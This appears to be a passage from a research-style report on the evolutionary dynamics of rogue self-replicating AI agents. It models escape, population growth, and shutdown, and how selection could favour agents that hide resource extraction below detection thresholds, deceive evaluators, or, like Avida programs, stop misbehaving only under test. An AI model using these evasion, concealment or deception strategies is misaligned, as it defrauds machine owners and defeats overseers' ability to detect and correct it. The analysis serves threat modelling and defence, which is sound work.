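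The person who launches the first agent may also want a share. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy keeps a wallet for its own needs and sends part of its surplus to its developer. They think such arrangements are likely to appear early, because the income gives developers a reason to build the agents. If the developer takes a quarter of the surplus in the first example, growth falls from 0.15 to 0.10 a day. A variant that stopped paying would, within 100 days, become about 150 times as common relative to the copies that still paid, as long as there was room to grow. Selection would therefore tend to end the payments unless the developer could enforce them.

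### How large could a rogue population become?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of rogue replication in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, cites it for the claim that replication would let AI systems operate beyond human control. The survey also argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. This would mean that defenders could no longer raise the removal rate above the birth rate. Reliable copying doesn't guarantee that, because even if every copy installs perfectly, the population shrinks when copies are removed before they can earn enough to pay for their replacements.

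Much of the argument since has been about hardware. Some people who take the threat seriously don't claim that rogue agents could hold as much as 5% of the world's GPUs. They expect that governments and companies can shut such agents out of most of the supply, and will get better at it as sellers vet buyers of new chips more carefully. Sceptics add that crime may be hard to stop, but paying for computing power is easier to block. Others reply that blocking it would mean checking everyone who rents a server with eight high-end GPUs, including a great many legitimate customers.

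*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an independent variation on the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts that the first rogue AIs will appear in mid-2026 and grow exponentially to about 100,000 by November. Starting from one copy at the beginning of July, the population would have to double about every week. That is slower than in the first budget example, so the growth rate is not absurd, but the start date seems to have been too early. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had already broken out of their test environments and into other people's computers, but still classed full escape as hypothetical.

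The number of copies is also a poor measure of what they could do together, because copies running on hijacked household devices would each have very little computing power.

### When more copies help each other

In the crowding example, each additional copy makes it harder for the others to multiply. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, examine the opposite case, in which agents work together to break into machines and larger groups succeed more often. Ecologists call this the Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

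In their model, all N agents make a joint attempt to add more agents, which succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost. The population therefore grows if κp(N) is greater than μ, or in other words if the chance of success exceeds μ/κ. If the agents worked independently, this chance would be the same for a group of any size, and the population would either grow from the start or never. With collaboration, Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by a fixed proportion. A group that is too small then shrinks, while a larger group of identical agents grows. The dividing line is

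N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

where p_ref is the success rate measured in a group of size N_ref, and β describes how much collaboration helps.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to grow. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4% (β = 0.035), but a group of more than about 463 would grow. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population decline and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe in any number. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled settings, and measure how the success rate changes.

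The estimate is very sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for replication. Doubling β would lower the threshold from 463 agents to 86. Crawley and Tanaka based the shape of their curve on other tasks, such as mathematics problems and reproducing software. They note that OpenAI has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks for groups of up to 16 agents, although it has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem. They present theirs as a toy model and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold.

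Two of their assumptions favour takeoff: machines never become scarce, and a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. The success rate doubles between 16 and 463 agents, so if the removal rate doubled as well, a group of 463 would still shrink. A threshold, if there is one, would also help defenders, because they would only have to push the population below it rather than find every copy.

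### Losing many copies at once

The budget treats removals as separate events, as if different administrators each noticed one copy and deleted it. In that case, a lineage with more copies is less likely to die out. With the first set of figures, and births and removals happening at random, a lineage that starts from one copy has a 25% chance (1/R0) of dying out, and one that starts from ten copies has a chance of about one in a million.

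But copies of the same agent often depend on the same things. Suppose a single event with a 5% chance per day removes all the copies together, instead of each being removed separately. The average removal rate is still 0.05, and the expected number of copies at any later date is unchanged. But the whole population now has a 95% chance of being gone within 60 days, however large it has become. The expected number stays high only because the population would grow so much in the 5% of cases where it survives.

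Averages can mislead in the same way when an event removes only some of the copies. If the first example also included an event that strikes once every ten days on average and removes 90% of the copies, each copy's risk of loss would rise by 0.09 a day to 0.14, still below the birth rate of 0.2. The average size across many such populations would therefore grow, but a typical population would shrink by about 8% a day, because it needs 15 days to recover from each event and the next one usually comes sooner.

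The seedbox fleet has several weak points of this kind. All its servers come from one marketplace, and the program cannot switch to another. A price rise there would slow reproduction across the fleet, and an outage would stop it. Every server also checks a shared code repository once a minute and installs whatever it finds, without verifying who wrote it. Anyone who gained control of that repository could shut down the whole fleet almost at once. Agents that share a wallet would have a similar weakness.

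Personality self-replicators could be just as exposed if they all rely on one company's model, as the GPT-4o personas did. A software patch works more slowly than a cutoff by the provider. If all the copies enter new machines through the same flaw, patching it everywhere stops reproduction but leaves existing copies running. At a removal rate of 0.05 per day, about half would still be running after two weeks, and any that found another way into new machines could start reproducing again.

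The average removal rate is therefore a good guide when copies fail separately, or when shared failures are rare and leave many survivors. When nearly all the copies depend on one provider or one flaw, the share that doesn't depend on it matters more than the average rate. If a provider closes and 10% of the copies were using a different one, the population recovers in about 15 days at the original growth rate. Copies inherit their choice of provider, so almost all of the new population would use the other provider, and closing the first one again would have little effect.

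## What changes when programs design their own descendants?

Random mutation can only produce designs close to the ones a population already has. An agent that writes code could deliberately give its successor a different model, a new scaffold or a rewritten copying routine in one step. Harris built his 2026 model for such directed variation.

### A tree of programs

Harris replaces reversible mutation with an endless tree of programs. The first program is the root, and each branch runs from a program to a possible successor. No branch leads back, because a program has so many possible successors that returning to an earlier design is very unlikely. One terabyte of memory can hold any of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs. Nearly all of them would crash, but the number that work is probably still enormous.

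Two quantities determine what happens on the tree. One is the probability that a running program proposes a particular successor, which depends only on the program's code and the computer it runs on. The other is the program's fitness f, the computing resources that people allocate to its descendants. People can't choose what a program proposes, but they can decide whether to run it. They might base f on how well the program does a set task, or on their own judgment after talking to it. The mathematics would be the same if nobody were choosing and f reflected how well a program spread.

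Suppose 100 copies of a program have fitness 1.2, and the program proposes successor X three times out of four and Y otherwise. The next generation contains 90 copies of X and 30 of Y. Repeating this calculation for every program in each generation gives the makeup of the population at any later generation.

### The lineage exponent

A program's own fitness can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Suppose lines A and B each start with one unit of population. Line A has a fitness of 1.2 in every generation, while line B has a fitness of 0.9 in the first generation and 1.5 in every later one.

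| Generation | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 34.6 |

Line B is smaller than the other line for two generations, then overtakes it and widens its lead. Keeping only the larger line after the second generation would have eliminated Line B.

Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent, which is the value that the s-th root of the number of descendants after s generations approaches as s grows. For line A this root is always 1.2. For line B it is about 1.43 after ten generations and 1.49 after a hundred, and it approaches 1.5 because one bad generation matters less and less. If a lineage branches, the exponent uses the average fitness of all its members in each generation. When two lineages have different exponents, the share of the one with the higher exponent approaches 100%.

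A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's. Suppose a program P designs the founder of line A half the time and the founder of line B the other half. P's descendants include all of line B's, at half the number and one generation late. Neither the halving nor the delay changes the long-run growth factor, so P's exponent is at least 1.5. The same reasoning applies to any ancestor and descendant. Fitness can rise along a line, as it does in line B, but the ancestor's exponent already includes that rise.

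In one of Harris's examples, each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The root has fitness 1, the first step changes fitness by a half, the next by a quarter, and so on. A line that always takes the better step approaches a fitness of 2, so the root's exponent is 2. A line that takes the worse step first drops to 0.5, and no later improvements can bring it above 1. The population share of any line that has ever taken a worse step eventually vanishes.

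Equal exponents don't guarantee survival. If one line keeps a fitness of 1 while another of the same initial size has fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on in successive generations, both have an exponent of 1. But after 99 generations the second line is a hundredth as large as the first, and it keeps shrinking.

### When does fitness rise?

Nothing so far guarantees that fitness rises. If each program designs only one successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent, selection has no alternatives to act on and fitness falls towards zero. In the Price equation, the whole decline appears in the transmission term, which Fisher's theorem assumes to be zero. Even a capable program could keep designing worse successors, either because it misjudges them or because it accepts a temporary loss, as in line B, in the hope of a gain that never comes.

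Harris therefore looks for conditions that would prevent such a decline. A mild one, η-preservation, requires every program to have at least some fixed probability η (eta), greater than zero, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. A program could meet this condition by sometimes proposing a copy of itself.

Under η-preservation, the long-run average growth factor is at least η × f*, where f* is the highest fitness that the root's descendants can reach or approach. If f* is 2, this floor is 1.8 when η is 0.9 but only 0.2 when η is 0.1, which is a weak guarantee. Average fitness may also never settle. Harris gives an example in which it eventually alternates forever between two values because the programs keep producing bad successors alongside good ones.

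The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. Harris proves that under this condition, if f* is finite, average fitness converges to f* and the share of programs with fitness close to f* approaches 100%.

The proof works by showing that locked copies of very fit programs outgrow everything else. For example, if f* = 2 and η = 0.05, we can choose a threshold of 1.95. Some program above the threshold must eventually appear, since fitness can get as close to 2 as one likes. Its locked copies then multiply by more than 1.95 in every generation. Programs with fitness of 1.95 or less can't multiply faster than that. Unlocked programs above the threshold have a fitness of at most 2, and at least 5% of their successors are locked copies, which leaves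 a growth factor of at most 1.9 for the rest. So the locked copies above the threshold take over. The same argument works for any threshold closer to 2.

The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. A locked line with fitness 1.96, competing with a population growing by a factor of 1.95 per generation, needs about 900 generations to go from equal numbers to a lead of 100 to 1. The maximum is only the best fitness reachable from the program that people started with. Traits that increase f become more common, including deception if deceiving people brings in more resources.

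Locking also has a drawback. As fitness converges, nearly the whole population becomes locked copies, which design nothing new, so any further improvement has to come from a shrinking minority of unlocked programs.

The proof fails if fitness has no upper limit, because a new unlocked program can then be so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring outnumber all the locked copies made before it. Suppose 5% of those offspring are locked copies, 1% are a still fitter design and 94% are useless. If each new design is sufficiently fitter than the last, about 94% of the population can be useless generation after generation, even though average fitness reaches ever higher values. Harris doesn't know whether average fitness could also keep falling back to low levels.

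### Rare variants can still cause a catastrophe

The convergence theorem describes shares of the population, and a small share can still be many programs. Suppose a million copies include one dangerous variant, and each generation the population grows by 50% while the dangerous share falls by 10%. After 20 generations, that share has fallen by 88%, but there are about 400 dangerous copies.

A destructive program may do its damage the first time it runs, even if people then give it no further resources and its fitness is zero. Harris shows that the population's average value to people converges along with fitness if a program's expected value depends smoothly on its fitness and the harm has a limit. Without that limit, even a tiny chance of one disastrous program can outweigh the good done by all the others. The result also assumes that the population's value is the sum of each program's separate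 contribution, which leaves out harm that programs cause together.

### What the model leaves out

In Harris's model, programs don't communicate, but real agents already work together in large numbers. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of roughly 10,000 agents that shared intermediate findings while working on a famous mathematics problem. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts division of labour and specialisation among many agents as one route to repeated self-improvement. If line A could learn line B's design, line A's growth factor could rise from 1.2 to 1.5. The lineage exponent would then depend on more than a program's own descendants, and the proof that it can't rise would no longer hold.

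The model also leaves out strategy. Each program's fitness is fixed, whatever the others do, and programs can't change how they design successors in response to rivals or to people. η-locking requires an unchanged copy to keep its parent's fitness, but when people divide a limited supply of computing power by comparing programs, such a copy receives less as its rivals improve. Greedy programs could also lower every program's growth as they spread, like those sharing a computer in the earlier example.

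The tree also rules out recombination, in which a successor takes code from two or more lines. With recombination, two mediocre programs that had each solved half of a problem could produce a good one, and an archived design from an extinct line could come back into use, so losing potential would be less final than the model implies. But recombination wouldn't always help, because it can separate parts that only work together.

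The model also leaves out random variation, because it tracks expected numbers. If line B began with a single copy and offspring numbers followed a Poisson distribution, it would have a 41% chance of dying out in its first generation, before its advantage appeared.

Harris does not describe how a program arrives at its proposals. Lo and Zhao model one way, in which agents produce several variants of themselves, score them and keep the best. In their model, each individual inherits a probability of taking one of two actions. In every generation the environment favours one action for everyone, and individuals that took the other leave no offspring. If the environment favours the first action 70% of the time, the line that grows fastest in the long run takes that action 70% of the time. A line that always took the first action would die out as soon as the environment favoured the second.

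How well directed variation works depends on how accurate its scoring rule is. If the rule wrongly treats 50% as ideal, the agents approach 50%, and their growth factor stays about 8% below the best possible. Testing more variants only gets them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. Selection on actual offspring can eventually correct the mistake, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow.

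### Would agents refuse to change?

Some writers on AI expect capable agents to limit how much their successors differ from them. The argument applies to agents that have goals, meaning they choose actions they expect to bring about a particular outcome. Such an agent is less likely to achieve its present goal if it creates a successor that pursues a different one. It therefore has a reason to copy itself exactly, or to check that each new design keeps the same goal. If every agent did this, goals would not vary, and selection could not change them.

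In *The Basic AI Drives*, an early discussion of the subject, Omohundro (2008) described several tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. Because even a subtle change of goal could affect everything an agent did afterwards, he expected agents to study themselves closely before modifying anything.

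In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this goal-content integrity. He thought it could matter more than survival to software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy ends. But he limited the argument to final goals. An agent will routinely change its intermediate goals as it learns, and can also improve its skills. A lineage could therefore keep one final goal permanently while its speed, running costs and ability to avoid removal continued to evolve. Omohundro likewise expected agents to keep improving themselves, and thought trying to stop them was hopeless.

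Exact copying would prevent other heritable changes as well as changes of goal. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) discussed a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying nanomachines so that changing one bit would scramble all of the instructions. Such machines would have almost no heritable variation. He allowed for errors inherited outside the instructions, but expected them to make little difference. In his example, an error shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. Even with unlimited room to grow, the faster machines would need about 3,000 years to double their numbers relative to the others.

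Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that many agents would avoid improving themselves. Like people who build a more capable AI, an agent that builds a more capable successor can't be sure what the successor will do. Giving the successor the same goal may not solve the problem. If an agent's goal is to maximise the number of paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same instruction will maximise its own output and compete with its parent for steel. To avoid this, the goal would have to be to maximise the total number of paper clips, regardless of who makes them.

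Salib predicted that if the AIs could decide, progress would pause for a time once they reached roughly human ability. They would see the danger of building a successor but not yet know how to make one safe. Agents that now rewrite their own code do so because researchers instruct them to, so their behavior is weak evidence for or against the prediction.

### How well could an agent check its successors?

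Everitt, Filan and colleagues put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They found that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges the future by its current goal. If it instead judged the future by the goal it would have at that time, it could do better by switching to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

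*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that vets its successors. The agent could build petrol or electric cars and preferred petrol. It avoided creating a successor whose reward for electric cars was high enough to change what the successor built, but a smaller increase made no difference to its behaviour. But if petrol cars later became impossible to make, and a new product had a value between the old and new rewards for electric cars, the original would choose the new product and the successor would choose electric cars. An agent that didn't foresee this would allow the smaller increase, so goals could drift through a series of changes that each seemed harmless.

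Small mistakes in choosing modifications can also add up. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that value each later step a little less than the one before, by a factor γ. If each choice can fall short of the best one by a value of up to ε, the worst possible loss after t steps is

ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1−γ)

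After about 67 steps with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss can reach its maximum, which is everything the agent could have achieved. The agent gives little weight to harm in the distant future when it chooses, so it can accept a modification that causes great harm later.

Tětek and colleagues found that mistaken beliefs are less dangerous. With the same γ, an agent whose beliefs about its environment are off by 0.01 can lose about a sixth of the total, but the loss doesn't grow with further modifications. These are worst cases, for agents that nobody can correct and that can change themselves in any way. The comparison also assumes that an agent knows exactly what it is turning itself into, which an agent that trains new weights does not. Salib points out that training can produce intermediate goals that nobody chose, and that in 2024 no one knew how to read them from a model. In Salib's account,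 a successor whose goal had drifted would defend the new one, so a mistake could be hard to reverse.

An agent that upgraded its model but kept its text files might also lose its goal, just as the prompts of the GPT-4o personas generally failed to reproduce those personas on other models.

An agent's goals might also change because it comes to understand itself better. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares the goals that programmers give an AI with the drive to reproduce that genes gave humans, who understand that drive and often deliberately act against it. The comparison is weaker for an agent that explicitly calculates how well each action serves a stated goal, because genes never gave humans such a calculation. It fits language models better, because their aims come largely from training.

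Existing prototypes have trouble preserving their behaviour as they change themselves. In *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, Robol and Giorgini (2026) built an agent for a simulated delivery game that starts without goals and uses a language model to write new goals and code when its existing ones are inadequate. The agent found workable goals by itself, but in preliminary tests it was poor at carrying behaviour forward, especially as the environment became more complex. However, many current systems change their behaviour without changing the procedure that updates them, according to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026). In those systems, a check built into that procedure would stay in place even if the agent were unreliable.

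### Errors and less careful rivals

Computers can make accidental copying errors extremely rare. *Deconfusing AI and evolution* discusses the objection that whatever corrects errors can itself go wrong, so it needs a corrector too, and so on. Redundancy partly answers this. If three copies of a checking program vote, and each fails independently once in a thousand times, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. But voting doesn't help if all three share a flaw.

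Even a very low error rate may be too high, because some errors need to happen only once. A comment on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* imagines machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. One mutation that disables the circuit would start a line that never stops copying itself. Yudkowsky's argument rules out a long series of improvements, but this failure doesn't require one. Similarly, if one in a million copies of an agent lost the routine for checking its successors, ten million copies would include about ten such agents.

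Whether careless agents would then spread depends on how often their designs fail. Suppose careful agents each leave an average of 1.2 copies per generation, while careless ones redesign themselves freely and would leave 1.5 if every successor worked. If 10% of the successors fail, the careless agents leave 1.35 and grow from 1% of the population to half in about 39 generations. If 25% fail, they leave only 1.125 and the careful agents outgrow them. Careful agents could also make up some of the difference with safe improvements, such as faster processors, that don't change their goals.

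Salib responds to the problem of competition by suggesting that agents might cooperate to prevent self-improvement. He cites work in game theory suggesting that AIs can solve such problems more easily than people. But agreement among most agents isn't enough if a few that refuse can outgrow the rest. The others would have to find those few and remove them, or cut off their resources.

Rivals and partners can also give an agent a reason to change its own goal. Bostrom notes that if others can inspect an agent's goals, it may get better deals by making promise-keeping a final goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a more powerful AI that captures a paper-clip maker and orders it to value ecosystems instead. The captive would comply if it expected this to lead to more paper clips than refusing. In both cases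 the agent changes its goal to serve the one it already has, so caution alone would not prevent the change.

Harris calls a lineage that copies itself exactly "locked", and its lineage exponent equals its fitness. A locked lineage can dominate permanently if its fitness is already close to the highest reachable. If it locks earlier, any lineage that keeps changing and reaches a higher exponent will eventually displace it, unless someone keeps removing its rivals.

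## When does selection favour agents that extract value undetected?

In the budget for self-replicating agents, each copy had a fixed removal rate, whatever it did to its host. In practice, a copy that takes more money or computing power is more likely to be noticed. Parasites face a similar problem, because they multiply by using up a host they still need. Biologists have studied for decades how much harm to the host selection favours, and part of their answer applies to software.

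### How much harm should a parasite do?

Biologists call the harm a parasite does to its host virulence, and often measure it by how many infected hosts die. Most of them once expected parasites to become harmless in the end, since a parasite that kills its host also ends its own chance to spread. Anderson and May (1982) argued that evolution could lead to many different outcomes, depending on how virulence and transmission are linked. In the standard model based on their work, the reproduction number is

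R0 = βN/(α + γ + μ)

where β is the transmission rate, N the density of hosts, α the rate at which the infection kills hosts, γ the rate at which hosts recover and μ their death rate from other causes. If a strain could lower α and change nothing else, its R0 would rise and the harmless strain would win after all. Selection stops at an intermediate level only if milder strains have some other disadvantage, such as transmitting more slowly or losing sooner to the immune system. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* treats this trade-off as a constraint that modellers add, because nothing in the formula itself requires it.

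In the usual version, a strain that takes more from its host transmits faster but kills the host sooner. According to *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, pathogens evolve maximum virulence if transmission rises in proportion to virulence, and intermediate virulence if each increase adds less transmission than the last.

### The myxoma virus in rabbits

The best-known example began in 1950, when scientists released the myxoma virus in Australia to control European rabbits. It killed 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, usually within 10 to 12 days. Mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus on their mouthparts from the skin of one rabbit to the next, so a rabbit that lives longer with the disease passes it on more often.

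Slightly milder strains of myxoma virus dominated within two years, though they still killed 90% to 99% of infected rabbits, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) report that most strains collected between 1951 and 1980 killed 60% to 95% of laboratory rabbits, with average survival times of 17 to 28 days. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that rabbits' immune systems could control the mildest strains, which kept those strains from taking over.

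Anderson and May used these data to show that a strain of intermediate virulence would have the highest R0. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* notes that their calculation, unlike the usual version of the trade-off, held the transmission rate constant and relied on evidence that deadlier strains caused longer infections in rabbits that survived. Massad later reached a similar conclusion from transmission data.

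Wild rabbits then evolved resistance, and some virus strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original virus had. Kerr and colleagues tested five strains from 2012 on fully susceptible laboratory rabbits, and three killed every animal. They see this as part of an arms race in which the virus evolved to overcome the rabbits' resistance. Better defences can therefore raise the level of harm that selection favours.

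### How general is the trade-off?

Evidence from other diseases is patchier. *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission* (Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 6,000 papers and combined the results of 29 studies. It found strong evidence that parasites replicating faster inside a host do more harm and transmit better. But the results varied too much to show whether the gain in transmission levels off, and there was too little data to test the theory's other two core relationships. This levelling off makes intermediate virulence the best strategy, but models typically assume it and few experiments have tested it, according to *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*.

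In a different criticism, *Death is overrated* (Kennedy 2023) calculated how much a pathogen loses when its hosts die and found that the loss is tiny for most human diseases. Suppose an infection lasts five days, causes one new infection a day and kills almost nobody. A mutant that transmits 1% faster would spread even if it killed about 1% of the people it infected. By this reasoning, a common cold virus could become as deadly as COVID-19 for a very small gain in transmission, but none ever has.

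Kennedy proposes that detection is often the larger disadvantage. People who feel ill stay at home, and others avoid them. If a fraction D of infections is noticeable and each of these transmits less by a fraction f, R0 is multiplied by 1 − fD. A strain that keeps the average patient at home one day in five loses a fifth of its opportunities to spread, so it would have to transmit 25% faster to compensate. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, people with flu-like illness had 75% fewer contacts per day. When researchers injected wild house mice with a substance that made them feel ill, 40% of the mice cut themselves off from their social groups entirely. Kennedy concedes that such data are scarce and that journals may favour studies that find large effects.

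This version of the trade-off suits software better than the original. An agent that diverts computing power rarely destroys the machine it runs on, so the greater risk to the agent is that the owner notices it. Kennedy also suggests that better detection could select for milder diseases, as long as more harmful strains remain easier to detect. That condition might not hold for programs that can disguise what they take.

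### A model of extraction

A small model shows how this could work for agents. Suppose that a copy takes an amount of value e from its host each day, and that its birth rate is

b = k√e

The square root makes the benefit level off, since taking four times as much only doubles the birth rate. Suppose also that the removal rate is

h = δ + ce

where δ (delta) is the removal rate of a copy that takes nothing, perhaps because owners sometimes wipe their machines, and c measures how much each unit of extraction adds to the risk.

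As before, R0 is b/h. A small increase in e raises b by a proportion of 1/(2e) per unit of e, and h by a proportion of c/(δ + ce). R0 peaks where these proportions are equal, at e = δ/c. The growth rate r = b − h peaks where the extra births per unit of e, k/(2√e), equal the extra removals, c, which happens at e = k²/(4c²).

With the invented values k = 1, δ = 0.05 and c = 0.5, R0 is highest at an extraction of 0.1, but growth is fastest at 1.0 when hosts are plentiful.

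| | Restrained (e = 0.1) | Greedy (e = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate per day | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Removal rate per day | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Growth rate when hosts are plentiful | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| R0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

While hosts are plentiful, one greedy founder has about 90 descendants after ten days and one restrained founder has about nine. As the hosts fill up, only a share u of copying attempts finds a free host, and the birth rate falls to u times its original value. The greedy variant replaces itself only if u is at least 0.55, while the threshold for the restrained variant is 0.32. When u has fallen to 0.32, the greedy variant is losing about a fifth of its copies every day. Selection therefore shifts from favouring greed to favouring restraint as an expanding population becomes crowded, much like the shift from r-selection to K-selection in biology.

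In the model, defenders can also remove more copies by doubling δ, which means wiping machines twice as often whatever is running on them, or by doubling c, which means investigating unusual losses more thoroughly. Either change lowers the highest possible R0 from 3.2 to 2.2. Wiping machines more often doubles the extraction level that gives the highest R0, from 0.1 to 0.2, because extracting less does less to prolong a copy's life if the copy will soon be wiped anyway. Investigating losses more thoroughly halves that level to 0.05.

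These results depend on the assumption that the birth rate rises with the square root of e. If it rose with e to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5, the extraction with the highest R0 would be 0.4 instead of 0.1. If it rose in direct proportion to e, more extraction would always raise R0. The earlier budget had this proportional relationship, because every spare dollar bought the same fraction of a new copy. Diminishing returns are more plausible when suitable hosts are hard to find, because extra money or computing power then speeds up copying less and less. Nobody has measured how the birth rate of real agents changes with extraction.

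### Hidden and greedy

Now suppose a variant conceals its activity, perhaps by disguising its network traffic or running only when the owner is away. The concealment cuts c to a third of its former value, but the extra work lowers k from 1 to 0.9.

If extraction stays at 0.1, concealment raises R0 from 3.2 to 4.3. But a hidden copy can also take more without being removed as quickly, so the best extraction rises to 0.3, where R0 is 4.9. The removal rate there is 0.1 a day, the same as for the restrained variant without concealment. Each copy still lasts ten days on average but takes three times as much from its host. An owner who only counted how often copies were found would not notice the change.

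An agent that stays hidden therefore does not always take little, but it does when detection works by a threshold. If owners immediately delete any agent that takes more than 0.05 a day and otherwise act as before, the best extraction rate for the agent is just under 0.05. R0 is then about 3.0, only slightly below the original 3.2. Selection produces small thefts that nobody investigates, and a lineage could take more in total only by spreading to more hosts.

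Concealment can also lower an agent's R0 if it reduces k too much. The best possible R0 in this model is k/(2√(δc)), so cutting c to a third raises it only if the agent keeps more than about 58% of its original k. If hiding halved k, the best R0 would fall to 2.7 and selection would favour agents that made no effort to hide. Even if defenders can't detect everything, a check that forces agents to work slowly or avoid the most profitable hosts may make concealment a disadvantage.

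An agent can also be detected by signs that have little to do with how much value it extracts, such as the large file transfer when it copies its own weights. If network operators look for such transfers, they make it riskier for agents to reproduce but not to extract value, and selection would favour agents with smaller weight files.

### When several agents share a host

According to Kennedy, the variant with the highest R0 wins only if the population is at equilibrium and the model leaves out complications such as differences between hosts, local spread and infection by more than one strain. For agents, crowding would have to reduce every variant's birth rate by the same proportion. If one variant runs on office computers and another on household devices, both can persist even if their R0 values differ.

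Shared hosts change the result most. Suppose two unrelated agents run on the same machine, and the more they take in total, the more likely the owner is to wipe it, removing both. Each agent gets all the benefit of its own extraction, but the added risk of removal falls on both. If one agent takes e and the other takes x, the removal rate is δ + cx + ce, and the first agent's R0 is highest when e = x + δ/c. With the original numbers, δ/c is 0.1, so each agent does best by taking 0.1 more than the other, however much the other takes.

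No level of extraction is stable in that case, because a variant that takes more can always invade. The two agents would do best together if each took 0.05, which would give each an R0 of 2.2. If escalation pushed both above about 0.9, each would have an R0 below 1 and the population would shrink even with free hosts available.

The escalation would probably stop sooner. As agents became rarer, fewer of them would share a host, and selection would favour restraint again. Two copies of the same variant would also gain less from competing, because harming one harms their shared lineage. An agent might remove its rivals from a machine before settling there, which would also restore the conditions for restraint. But where many unrelated agents have access to the same accounts or processors, the calculation for a single occupant underestimates how much they will take.

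### Avida programs that stopped copying under test

The model represents detection only as a number. In an experiment with Avida, the system of self-copying programs, the environment included a detector, and the programs evolved ways to evade it. Charles Ofria, a co-author of the 2003 Avida study, describes the experiment in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018).

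Ofria was studying how programs adapt to high mutation rates. A program can do better by tolerating mutations, or by performing tasks that earn it processor time and so let it copy itself faster. To study tolerance alone, he set the system to pause at every mutation, move the mutant to an isolated test environment and measure how fast it copied itself there. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

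Replication rates should then have stopped rising, and at first they did, but later they began to climb. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, while those in the normal environment varied. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test inputs. The system therefore measured no improvement and returned them to the population, where they copied themselves faster than their parents.

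He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising, because programs had evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Those that passed went back to the population and benefited from performing the task there.

The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleted any program that would otherwise have out-copied its ancestors. A program that behaves at random can pass a single test by chance, and one pass is enough. Continuous measurement doesn't have that weakness, and programs can't detect when they are being measured because it happens in their normal environment.

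This case shows that evasion can evolve without intelligence or any representation of the tester, but not how often it does. It is one researcher's recollection, without published figures, and Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising. The Z80 programs that stopped early only under test relied on a similar signal in a processor register. In both cases, an accidental difference between test and normal conditions was enough for evasion to evolve.

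### Rewarding capability and deception together

Harris asks what happens when the people who allocate computing power can be fooled. In this part of his model, a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, f_C from real capability and f_D from deceiving its evaluators:

f = f_C + f_D

He proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every program sometimes produces a locked copy of itself, the population's average for both parts approaches the highest reachable value.

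Suppose capability can add up to 1.5 to a program's fitness and deception up to 0.5, and programs can reach every combination of the two. The highest possible fitness is 2.0, which requires both maximum values. A population whose deception stayed at 0.4 could average at most 1.9. The earlier theorem implies that average fitness approaches 2.0, so deception must approach 0.5, and deceptive programs outcompete honest ones that are equally capable.

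Harris adds capability and deception to get fitness, but the highest fitness would require the maximum of both under any formula in which more of either always helped, such as their product. The result depends instead on his assumption that the two are independent: any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. He does not test this assumption.

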